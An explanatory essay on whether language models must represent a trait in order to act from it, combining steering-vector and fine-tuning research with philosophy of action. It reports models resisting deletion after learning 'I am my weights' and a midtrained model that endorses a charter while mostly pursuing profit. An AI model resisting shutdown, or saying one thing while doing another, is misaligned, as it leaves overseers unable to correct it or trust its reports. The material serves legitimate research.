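# Whether a trained AI model must represent a trait in order to act from it

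## How traits are trained into models and how self-descriptions could relate to them

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to give them traits. A trait is a stable tendency to choose or act in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty, caution or a taste for risk. Trained models can also produce self-descriptions, statements that the model has some trait, and these often name the traits the developers intended. It is unsettled whether the self-description, or something inside the model that corresponds to it, helps cause the behavior, or whether the behavior has another cause and the self-description only accompanies it.

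In a simple example, an experimenter gives a model a long series of choices between a sure payment and a lottery with a bigger prize, and trains it to take the lottery every time. The training examples contain only the choices, with no description of the lottery as risky and no mention of the model's character. When the experimenter later asks the model what it is like, it answers "I am risk-seeking." Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, made a model like this from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model released by Google, following the design of an earlier experiment. Among other things, they asked it to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate its own risk predisposition from 0 to 100. The share of its answers to their test questions that fitted the training was 1.00.

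So the sentence is true, but the model didn't need to write it to make the choices, since it took the lotteries before anyone asked. Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in those models a sentence of this kind could come before a choice and influence it. The choices might still have required a self-attribution, which is an internal state that represents the model itself as having the trait, whether or not the model ever puts it into words. People mean several different things by "represent", but roughly, something in the network would stand for "I take risks" and not only for "take this lottery".

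### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Repeating this step produces an answer, one token at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the network as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

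Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns an input into an output. They differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same once training ends. An experimenter who has a model's weights can read its activations and change them while the model runs.

The lottery model uses the same weights on different inputs to pick a gamble and to answer a question about its character. If it does these in separate conversations, the two responses have only the weights in common. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that when both are in the same conversation, the model's choice may simply follow the answer it has just given, which doesn't require a lasting trait.

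### How developers change a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It trains the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and computer code totaling hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The resulting base model has no particular character. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) notes that a base model may continue a question with more questions, because questions often follow one another in its training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, the base model can already simulate both risk-takers and cautious people before anyone trains it on lottery examples.

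Some developers add midtraining, which continues pretraining-style training on chosen documents. The documents relevant here are about the values the developer intends the model to have. They look like ordinary articles or reports, not conversations with a user. For example, one might explain that a certain model is careful with money and why.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the assistant's part in example dialogues where a user asks something and an assistant answers well. It uses far less text than pretraining (Šekrst gives around 0.6 billion tokens against 4 trillion). The lottery example is supervised fine-tuning on dialogues that present a choice and give the gambling answer.

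In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, as with a mathematics problem, or from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Šekrst stresses that nobody looks at the model's internal states during this process. The same is true of the other training stages. Training adjusts whatever weights make the right text more likely, so rewarding the sentence "I am honest" directly reinforces only that sentence, and any effect on the model's honesty depends on how the network produces the sentence.

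The lottery model got its trait from examples of conduct. Developers of commercial models also write down the traits they want. A constitution is a document that describes the values and character a model should have, and character training is meant to give the model those traits. Lambert says in *An Introduction to Character Training* that this training uses no new algorithms, only the usual ones aimed more precisely at the model's manner and behaviour. He also contrasts Anthropic's constitution of 2022, whose principles were used as input to the training process, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which states how the finished model should behave. A model from either company may have been trained on both descriptions and demonstrations of a trait, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the descriptions. Experiments like the lottery one are artificial, but they separate the two kinds of training.

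Nearly all of these experiments use two other tools. One is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the experimenter trains while the original model stays fixed. In the common type called LoRA, if a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the adapted layer computes (W + sBA)x, where s is a constant and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights, while the smallest possible adapter, of "rank 1", has 8,000. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one rank-1 adapter in one layer was enough to make their risk-trained model describe itself correctly.

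A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to shift its output. In one common method, which Lambert describes, the experimenter runs the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on prompts that suppress it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the result to the activations should then push the model toward the trait without changing its weights.

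### Three accounts of the lottery model

On the driving account, the self-description, or the self-attribution behind it, is one cause of the conduct. On this view, training on lotteries gave the model something like the idea that it is a risk-taker, and the model gambles partly because of that idea. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, report the kind of result we would expect on this account. They trained models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, after filtering out anything that expressed a preference, intention or value. Models that had learned "I am my weights" then rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before.

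On the reporting account, one internal state produces both the conduct and the self-description, and the description does not contribute to the conduct. The lottery training strengthened some general state related to risk, which makes the model more likely to choose a gamble when offered one and to say "risk-seeking" when asked to describe itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, give this account a plausible mechanism. They trained adapters on the same sort of risky or safe choices and found that an adapter adds a roughly constant steering vector whatever text the model is processing. The tokens nearest to a safety-trained model's vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Their hypothesis, which they call fuzzy, is that the base model already has a representation of the concept, that many different tasks use it, and that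 fine-tuning strengthens it.

That would explain how a model trained only on choices can describe them, but it does not quite establish the reporting account. The vector might represent risk in general, or it might represent the model as a risk-taker. In the second case, the driving account fits equally well.

On the separate-learning account, a model's conduct and self-description come from different training signals rather than a common source. They agree when the developer has trained both toward the same end, but they can also disagree. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) produced such a disagreement in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They midtrained a model on documents about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the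 model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

The accounts are easiest to tell apart by what each predicts when an experimenter changes one side only.

| Account | Change only the description | Change only the behaviour |
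|---|---|---|
| Driving | Choices move toward the new description | The description follows if the training worked through the self-attribution |
| Reporting | Choices stay as they were, provided the change did not reach the shared state | The description follows if the training worked through the shared state |
| Separate-learning | Choices stay as they were | The description stays as it was |

The lottery experiment belongs in the right-hand column. Its result counts against separate learning, at least for that model and that trait, but is consistent with both of the other accounts. The left-hand column does more to separate driving from reporting, but its proviso is hard to meet. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model on "I am risk-seeking" wants to change only the description, but the training adjusts whatever weights make that sentence more likely, and these may well include the ones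 behind the shared state. The model would then gamble more even if the reporting account were correct. A change in behavior after training on descriptions is therefore some evidence for the driving account, and stronger evidence if the experimenter can show that the training did not change the rest of the model.

### Why correlation cannot decide

It may seem that one could avoid all this by testing many models and checking whether those that describe themselves as risk-seeking also gamble more. A toy model shows what goes wrong. Let T be the strength of some underlying state, D the strength of the self-description and B the amount of gambling, and suppose that across a large collection of models

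D = T + e

B = T + cD + e′

where T, e and e′ are independent, each with variance 1. The terms e and e′ stand for everything else that affects the description and the behaviour. The number c is the effect of the description on the behaviour, so c = 0 is the reporting account and any c above zero is a version of the driving account.

When c = 0, D and B each have variance 2 and share only T, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2. A researcher would see a moderate correlation between what models claim and what they do. But if someone intervened to raise D by one unit while holding T and e′ fixed, B would not change.

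Now let c = 0.5. Then B = 1.5T + 0.5e + e′, which has variance 3.5 and covariance 2 with D. The correlation between B and D is 2/√7, or about 0.76, and forcing D up by one unit raises B by 0.5.

The two correlations differ, but we can't infer c from the difference without knowing how much noise there is, and nobody knows that. If c stays at zero and the variances of e and e′ shrink from 1 to about 0.32, the correlation is again 0.76, even though the description has no effect. The individual variances can be matched too. If T has a variance of 1.5, e has a variance of 0.5, and B is 4T/3 plus independent noise of variance 5/6, then D and B have exactly the same variances and covariance as in the c = 0.5 case. If all the quantities are normally distributed, studying more models would never distinguish the two cases. Separate learning can also produce a correlation, since a developer who wants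 a cautious model will tend to train both cautious talk and cautious choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues make the corresponding point about real models. They list several internal arrangements that fit the same inputs and outputs, and conclude that "output agreement alone is weak evidence of a shared disposition." Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a questionnaire and a gambling task may put the model into internal states too different for a fair comparison.

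To address this, they added the same steering vector to the activations in both settings, which is about as close as anyone can come to changing D directly. They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two gambling tasks and two questionnaires. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people, or of broad personality profiles, clearly affected the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They had no clear effect on gambling in any of 40 combinations. For those vectors, c appears to be about zero.

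This is strong evidence that one can change what a model says about risk without changing its choices. It is weaker evidence about what happened in the lottery model. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their gambling a great deal but barely changed their questionnaire answers, which does not fit easily with what Wang and colleagues saw after fine-tuning. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link that is weak beforehand. If so, the right value of c might depend on how a model got its trait, and no single account would hold for all models.

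### What hangs on the answer

*On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda from July 2025, asks in general terms whether models acquire a functional self, how that self interacts causally with the model's self-model (roughly, what the model believes about itself), and whether people can learn to shape it. A functional self is a persistent cluster of values, preferences, outlooks and behavioural tendencies, whereas a persona is a role that a model can take up or put down. The agenda makes no claim about consciousness. Its author says self-models might turn out to be "essentially epiphenomenal", with no influence on behaviour even during training, and calls this plausible but surprising. The mention of training matters because a self-attribution could have no influence when the model makes a choice and still have affected which habits the model learned in training.

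The agenda's practical aim is to detect bad motives in a model before release and to build good ones. Both depend on which account is correct. Consider a developer who asks a finished model about its values and likes the answers. On the driving account, the answers point to one of the causes of the model's conduct, so a change in them would be a warning. On the reporting account, the answers reflect the model's traits but don't drive its conduct. They are useful evidence unless something has changed them without changing the traits, as training the model directly on the sentence "I am cautious" may do. On the separate-learning account, the answers mostly reflect what was in the training data.

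Šekrst reaches a similar standard from the philosophy of testimony. A model's statement about its inner state counts as evidence for that state only if the statement is about the model producing it and depends on the state it reports. She tested fairly small models' claims about consciousness, and none of the models met both conditions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is more directly about conduct. Across nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly fitted AI assistants in general. The paper advises treating such a description as a generic forecast and checking it against what the particular model does.

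The other practical question is whether training a model to describe good conduct also trains the conduct. Developers would like it to, since they can produce millions of documents about good character but cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a model will meet. If descriptions drive conduct, or if training on them happens to change the state that produces it, this training is an efficient way to make a model behave well in unfamiliar situations. If descriptions and conduct are learned separately, it makes a model talk more fluently about honesty without making it more honest. Such a model would also be harder to detect, because the easiest test is to ask it. Baines and colleagues' two charter models looked much the same in routine chat evaluations, although one mostly kept to the charter and the other mostly pursued profit.

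## What it can mean for a model to represent a trait

Someone who claims that the lottery model represents its taste for risk could mean any of five things.

1. Pattern: the model's outputs fit the description "takes risks" across many situations. This is a claim about outputs and nothing else.
2. Cause: one internal state produces the pattern, so changing that state would change many of the model's choices at once.
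3. Concept: the state that produces the pattern is also the model's general concept of risk-taking, which it uses to recognise a reckless investor in a news story or a gambler in a novel.
4. Self-attribution: an internal state represents the model itself as a risk-taker.
5. Self-report: when someone asks, the model answers that it takes risks.

If training had given the lottery model a hundred unrelated habits, one for coin flips, another for company shares and so on, the model could show the pattern without any one state causing all its choices.

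The model's choices could also have a single cause that has little to do with risk. The lottery in each training example had the bigger prize, so a state that favours the option with the larger number would produce the same choices. An experimenter could check by offering a sure 5,000 cents against an even chance of 120 dollars, because a model that favours larger numbers would take the cents.

The training may instead have strengthened a general concept of risk, which makes risky options more likely wherever they come up. Such a model might gamble just as readily when choosing for a friend, or predict that a stranger called Alex will gamble, because nothing in it ties risk to the model in particular. A model that attributes risk-taking to itself should treat its own choices differently from Alex's. It could still fail to report the trait, for instance if its developer had trained it to answer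 all questions about its character with "I'm an AI and have no preferences."

### Fitting a rule and following one

Philosophers argued about the difference between behavior that matches a rule and behavior caused by it long before anyone could examine that difference in a neural network. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, but each guides only the half who learned from it, since guiding speech means helping to cause it. Both systems also fit the speech of native speakers, but neither guides it, except through the little grammar those speakers learned at school.

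For Quine, a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it, which in the terms above takes both a cause and something like a self-report. Noam Chomsky, whose linguistics Quine was criticising, believed in something in between: native speakers follow rules that they have in mind but can't state. Quine didn't rule this out, but he objected that two equivalent grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the sentences people accept can't show which grammar they have in mind. The evidence would have to come from something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some inferences or rewordings and not others.

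Cause, concept and self-attribution all fall in this middle region, so Quine's demand for evidence applies to each. That demand is easier to meet for a language model than for a Danish schoolboy, because an experimenter can change the model's activations and see which of its choices change.

Quine's warning about asking native speakers still holds, though. He argued that if we don't know what would make one analysis of a sentence the real one, asking them won't help, because we would be asking a question we don't understand ourselves. Asking the lottery model whether it represents itself as a risk-taker has the same problem. If it answers yes, we have another self-report, and we still need to know what would make it true.

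### A chess program and its queen

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay in *Brainstorms*, Daniel Dennett recalls a chess program's designer saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

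*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the passage and describes several ways a program could come to play like this. It might consider moves by its low-value pieces first and turn to the queen only when none of them scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the program will run out of acceptable moves early and bring out the queen. Or it might try to control the centre of the board with poor tactics, and good opponents respond so that only the queen can defend its knights, in which case half of the explanation is how the opponents play.

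The lottery model's taste for risk could be of this last kind. If the experimenter always listed the lottery second, a habit of picking the second option would give the model a perfect score for gambling, and the taste for risk would disappear as soon as someone changed the order.

Cummins also considers a program that does contain the instruction to bring the queen out early, but only executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. He denies that this program believes it should bring out its queen. To have a belief, a system needs a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and test against evidence.

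These conditions suggest a test for self-attribution. If the lottery model represents itself as a risk-taker, it should be able to use that representation in unrelated tasks, for instance by advising a cautious user not to let it manage a pension. It should also revise that representation after reading a long record of its own careful choices. A model that only executes "take the lottery" would probably do neither.

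### Dispositions and their causes

Some philosophers doubt that we need to look beyond the pattern of behaviour. In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle treated belief as a disposition to act and react in certain ways under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves just as a normal human would. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know almost nothing about what is in his head.

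Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, revives Ryle's approach and adds dispositions to feel and to think. He argues that this account handles in-between cases well, where it is not quite right either to say that a person has a belief or to deny it. Traits have such cases too. For example, a model might take every lottery for money but refuse every gamble with a patient's health. A dispositionalist can describe what the model does in each setting without deciding whether it is "really" a risk-taker.

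Dennett's position is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it captures its behaviour simply and fairly accurately, and he accepts that a sophisticated enough chess machine would have beliefs.

Representationalists reply that a disposition needs a cause. Salt dissolves in water because of the way its ions hold together, and a model that keeps choosing lotteries must also have something in it that leads to those choices. Ryle would not have put it this way, since he did not think a disposition causes the behaviour that manifests it. The reply seems right, but it establishes only part of the causal sense and none of the other four. It shows that something inside the model produces each choice, which would also be true of the model with a hundred unrelated habits. And the structure of salt makes it dissolve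 without representing solubility. To establish a concept or a self-attribution, a representationalist has to show what the state stands for, perhaps by showing that it also enters into the model's inferences.

Schwitzgebel argues in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalism commits itself to too much about how a mind works inside. This objection is weaker against claims about language models, because anyone with the weights can test those claims, though the results may well support him. A dispositional account may be all someone needs to predict the lottery model's next choice, but finding out whether changing the model's self-description would change its gambling requires more, because that is a question about causes.

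### Three hard cases

| System | Pattern | Cause | Concept | Self-attribution | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of risky choices | Yes, for the questions in it | No single one | No | No | Yes, if the table has an entry for it |
| Thermostat set to 20°C | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if it has a display |
| Model playing a gambler | Yes, in the role | Probably | Probably | No | Only in character |

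A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each question with an answer. If the table gives the risky option for every choice, its outputs show a risk-seeking pattern, but changing one entry changes only that answer. The table can also pair "What are you like?" with "I am risk-seeking." That answer would be true, but nothing in the table would connect it to the choices. So a correct self-report doesn't establish that a model represents a trait in any of the internal senses.

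Unlike the table, the thermostat has a single state, its setting, that controls what it does in all weathers, so turning the dial changes all of that behaviour together. Whether the thermostat represents anything depends on the theory. On Fred Dretske's theory, something represents a condition if it has a part whose function is to be in a certain state only when the condition holds. His example is a marine bacterium with internal magnets, which lead it down toward water with little oxygen. By this standard, a thermostat's sensor represents the temperature of the room. But it doesn't represent the thermostat's own tendency to keep rooms warm, and the thermostat can't recognise the same tendency in another thermostat.

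A thermostat might also have a display that shows "20". The number comes from the same setting that controls the heating, so it is a grounded report, meaning one caused by the same internal state as the conduct it describes. But the display doesn't heat the room. This is the simplest case of the reporting account, and it shows that even a grounded report can exist without a self-attribution.

A language model that plays a character is a harder case, because the model plainly has the relevant concepts. To write a reckless gambler's lines well, it has to represent recklessness, and its choices in the role will be reckless, but it need not represent itself as reckless. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, saw behavior and self-description differ in this way in three open models. They instructed the models to take on 275 roles and had a judge model sort the answers. In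 some answers, the model fully adopted the role and never mentioned being an AI. In others, it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI.

The researchers also computed a direction that runs from the average of the adopted roles to the model's default Assistant character, then pushed activations the opposite way. They tested this on 50 roles close to the Assistant. In the role of a lawyer, for example, an unsteered model typically says that it is a language model that can help with legal questions. A slight push made the models more likely to take on the role completely, and a stronger one made them mystical or theatrical. Something inside these models therefore affects whether they identify with a role. The evidence is what the models said when asked who they were, so it shows a change in self-reports and only suggests a change in self-attribution.

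Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as also being a character, which training has made the default. If they are right, the difference between a trait of the model and a trait of a character it plays may be smaller than the table implies.

### Looking for the cause with persona vectors

The most common way to look for an internal state behind a trait is to build a persona vector, a kind of steering vector that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method needs only a short description of the trait. A language model turns the description into one set of instructions that encourages the trait and another that suppresses it, along with test questions and a scoring guide. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the vectors still work well when small open models write the instructions.

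The experimenter then asks the model the same questions under both sets of instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction for each trait. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and an "evil" answer is to keep the money and return the wallet. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenter discards answers that don't meet the cutoff, which is 50 for both scores in *Persona Matters* (2026).

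The rest is the usual subtraction for a steering vector, with the activations at a chosen layer averaged over all the tokens of each remaining answer. If h̄⁺ is the mean for the answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ is the mean for the answers that don't, the persona vector is

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism. It instead subtracts within each matched pair of answers and then averages the differences, which gives the same vector for the same set of answers.

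Steering then changes the activations h at that layer each time the model produces a token:

h ← h + αv

A larger α pushes harder toward the trait, and a negative α pushes away from it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used h ← h + cμv/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the typical length of the activations in the model they were steering. With c = 0.1, for example, the push is a tenth as long as a typical activation. They needed this version because they moved vectors between models whose activations differ a lot in size.

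Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) report the broadest measurement of the effects of steering in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, raising α in steps from 0 to 2.5, and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. They called a trait steerable if its score began below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Among 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and sycophancy, the average gain was 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. Exaggeration gained the most in both models.

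For the steerable traits, this is decent evidence of a cause, because adding one vector at one layer changes answers to many different questions. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison against random vectors of the same length, which Zeng and colleagues did not run. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran controls with random and shuffled vectors on four traits.

The evidence is much weaker for the traits that developers want. Trustworthiness, patience and all nine traits for carrying out tasks, including being ethical, already scored at least 70 in both models and gained 10 points or less. A trait that starts at 85 can't gain more than 15, so we can't tell from a small gain whether the vector captures what normally produces the trait. A better test would be to subtract the vector and see whether the trait weakens, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

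A failed attempt to build a vector doesn't show that the state is missing, either. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples when the instructions mentioned evil, so there were no examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector from a less restrained version of the model and added it to the original. The original's average score for evil then reached 62, though scores varied very widely between answers.

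### From cause to concept

Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closer to the concept sense. They built vectors from OLMo-3-7B at various points during its pretraining. The model couldn't yet follow instructions, so they gave it descriptions of a person called Alex who, for example, means to cause harm, and had it continue stories about what Alex would do. When they added the vectors to the finished chat model, those for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour all shifted its answers. The earliest usable vectors came from within the first 0.22% of pretraining. So a direction that distinguishes a cruel Alex from a kind one also makes the Assistant's answers crueller, as we would expect if the model has one concept of cruelty and uses it for both.

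That result is about what models write. For traits like rudeness or sycophancy, writing that way is itself the behaviour, but a person who writes boldly may still bet cautiously. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes an experiment by Frising and Balcells on the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology. Directions for these traits in a model's activations worked well for detecting the traits but less well for changing the model's behaviour. A model can evidently have a concept of a trait that does little to produce the trait.

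For risk, the separation looks nearly complete. None of the description-based vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues tested had a clear effect on gambling, including one that followed the persona-vector recipe with "risk-seeking and bold". Vectors built from a model's own choices did change its gambling, but they don't look like a concept of risk. Vectors from a card-turning task kept only 7% of their effect in a balloon-pumping task, and vice versa. The choice-based vectors also kept 92% of their effect on gambling when the researchers removed every component they shared with the description-based vectors.

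A third set of vectors came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible". These did affect gambling, but about two-thirds of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed components for surface cues, especially large quantities. A preference for larger numbers, rather than for risk, could therefore explain these models' behavior. The lottery model may be different, since fine-tuning may have strengthened the link between the concept of risk and the model's choices.

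### Why a persona vector does not show self-attribution

A verbal definition of risk-taking does not mention the model. The instructions address the model, but they tell it how to behave, so the vector may capture a trait the model is acting out on request, as with the gambler.

The subtraction adds a further problem. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations are a sum of parts. Let s represent the model itself, t risk-taking, b the model as a risk-taker, and r everything else. If t and b change sign when the instructions ask for caution, the two averages are

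h̄⁺ = s + t + b + r

h̄⁻ = s − t − b + r

and the persona vector is v = 2t + 2b. The part that represents the model has cancelled out, because it was the same in both. What remains is a mixture of the general concept and the self-attribution, and adding v to the activations pushes on both. If the model then takes more risks, the concept alone could be responsible.

The Alex vectors suggest that the concept alone is often sufficient. They come from text about somebody else, so they should contain no b, yet they steered the chat model. But raising t in a chat model may make it represent itself as cruel or rude, which could in turn affect its answers.

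A second subtraction would isolate the self-attribution. An experimenter could build one vector from texts where the model is bold or cautious, and another from texts in the same style about Alex being bold or cautious. Under the same simplification, the first is 2t + 2b and the second is 2t + 2b′, where b′ represents Alex as a risk-taker. Subtracting the second from the first removes the general concept and leaves 2b − 2b′. If adding this difference changed the model's own gambling but not its predictions about Alex, that would be evidence that a self-attribution affects conduct. If it changed only what the model says about itself, that would be evidence against the driving account, at least for risk.

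## Acting in line with a value and acting from it

Acting in line with a value means doing what fits it, for whatever reason, while acting from it means doing so because of the things that matter according to that value. Experiments can test whether a self-attribution affects a model's choices. Some philosophers make the further claim that nobody can act from a value without seeing themselves as having it. If they are right, a model with no self-attribution could do what a kind person does but could never act from kindness.

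Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even inexperienced customers such as children, because it is good for business. In *Kant's Groundwork*, Velleman compares two similar shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract customers, and the other would prefer to cheat them but doesn't, solely because it's forbidden. The two shops' accounts would look the same in an ordinary week.

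In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) rejects the explanation that the first shopkeeper's motive is bad because it's unreliable. She says that even in a world where the profit motive produced right actions every time, the shopkeeper's fairness would still be an accident, just as it is an accident when someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a great novel. A model that treats customers fairly in 10,000 test conversations could be fair by accident in the same sense.

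Aristotle draws the distinction in *Nicomachean Ethics* to answer a puzzle. People are supposed to become just by doing just acts, but only someone already just seems able to do them. He answers with a comparison to grammar. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone else's suggestion, whereas a grammarian produces it from his own knowledge. To act justly, a person must have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

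A model that treats customers fairly only because its prompt says so is like the person who acts on someone else's suggestion. But none of Aristotle's conditions requires the just person to know he is just. Aristotle does list knowledge as a condition, but he says it has "little or no weight" for the virtues, while the other two conditions count for everything.

### An argument that self-attribution is required

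The case for requiring a self-attribution can be set out in four steps.

1. To act from a value is to act for the reason that the value gives.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must grasp it.
3. To grasp the reason that a value gives, an agent must see the value as its own.
4. So an agent that acts from a value represents itself as having that value.

Suppose the value is kindness, and a neighbour can't carry her shopping upstairs. The first step seems right, but the reason kindness gives could be either that she needs help or that helping is what a kind person does. If it is the second, the conclusion nearly follows, because the agent is already thinking about kindness and probably about whether he measures up to it.

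Arpaly gives two examples that count against the second answer. Flaubert's Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor and feeds tramps in her kitchen, but she seems to be in love with the romance of being good. A man called Ron wants to do the right thing, but he believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is one of his own people, and he spares Tamara because she is one of them. Both care about being moral, but neither responds to what makes the act right. For Arpaly, an action deserves moral praise when the person does it for the reasons that make it right, so a kind person helps because the neighbour is in difficulty.

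Kant would object. He describes a man who enjoys making others happy, and says that the man's help has no true moral worth while it comes from sympathy. It has moral worth for the first time when grief has extinguished his sympathy and he still helps, purely from duty. But even this man only has to think that he ought to help, not that he is a dutiful person.

The second step depends on what "grasp" means. Zoë Johnson King defends a demanding version, on which a person does something accidentally if she has no idea she is doing that kind of thing. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton replies with the example of steering a bicycle. To turn left, a rider first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea they do this, but it isn't an accident, because they have learned to do it and do it reliably.

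Holton admits that this is a reflex, too fast to notice, and that moral choices are rarely like that. But the example shows that step two is true only in a weaker sense. The agent must register the fact that gives it a reason, and registering that fact must influence what it does. A sales model can't treat a customer fairly because the customer is ignorant unless it represents that ignorance in some way, but representing the ignorance is different from representing itself as fair.

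Step three is the weakest, because a value can be someone's own in two senses. It may move her whether or not she has noticed, or she may also recognise it as hers. The argument works only if acting for a reason requires her to recognise the value as hers, but of the two, only being moved by it is a plausible requirement.

Aristotle's puzzle also gets worse if every just act requires the agent to believe that she is just, because a learner must then hold that belief before she has ever acted from justice. A defender could reply that the belief is false at first and becomes true as she lives up to it, and some people may well acquire some traits that way. But a small child who gives her toy to a crying brother doesn't seem to need an opinion about her own character.

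### What Huckleberry Finn knew

The best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, he can't do it and says the man is white. Afterwards he decides that he is weak and has done wrong.

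Bennett (1974) brought the episode into philosophy in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. He points out that all of Huck's reasons support his conscience. Huck has arguments about property and about Jim's owner never having wronged Huck, and against them he has only a feeling for his friend. If Bennett is right, Huck is a poor counterexample, because he doesn't act for any reason.

Arpaly reads the story differently. Huck has spent weeks with Jim, who shares his language, knowledge and superstitions, and has come to perceive him as a person like himself, though he never consciously thinks this. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim. If that perception is why he can't betray Jim, he acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is a good reason or that he is acting from it. Arpaly adds that a mere instinct, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes,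 would earn him no credit.

On this reading, Huck acts from a value even though he describes himself falsely. Arpaly thinks such people are common, and gives the example of a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. She developed the view in her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003).

Some critics argue that Huck has the missing thought after all. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) argues that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for responsiveness without awareness. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) offers a Kantian version, in which Huck acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity. James Montmarquet accepts that Huck lacks the belief that he should help Jim, and concludes that Huck deserves no praise. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*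 (2012) rejects that conclusion by appealing to our everyday moral responses to other people.

Holton notes that Twain, for a reading tour in the 1890s, added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that Huck had no settled belief that he was acting wrongly. Huck's conscience and his heart pulled him in opposite directions, and he could recognise both as moral. Holton calls acting for a moral reason without any awareness of it "moral blindsight", after the condition in which people respond to things they are not aware of seeing. He thinks it is possible but rare, and finds that Oskar Schindler, another standard example, knew why he was saving people.

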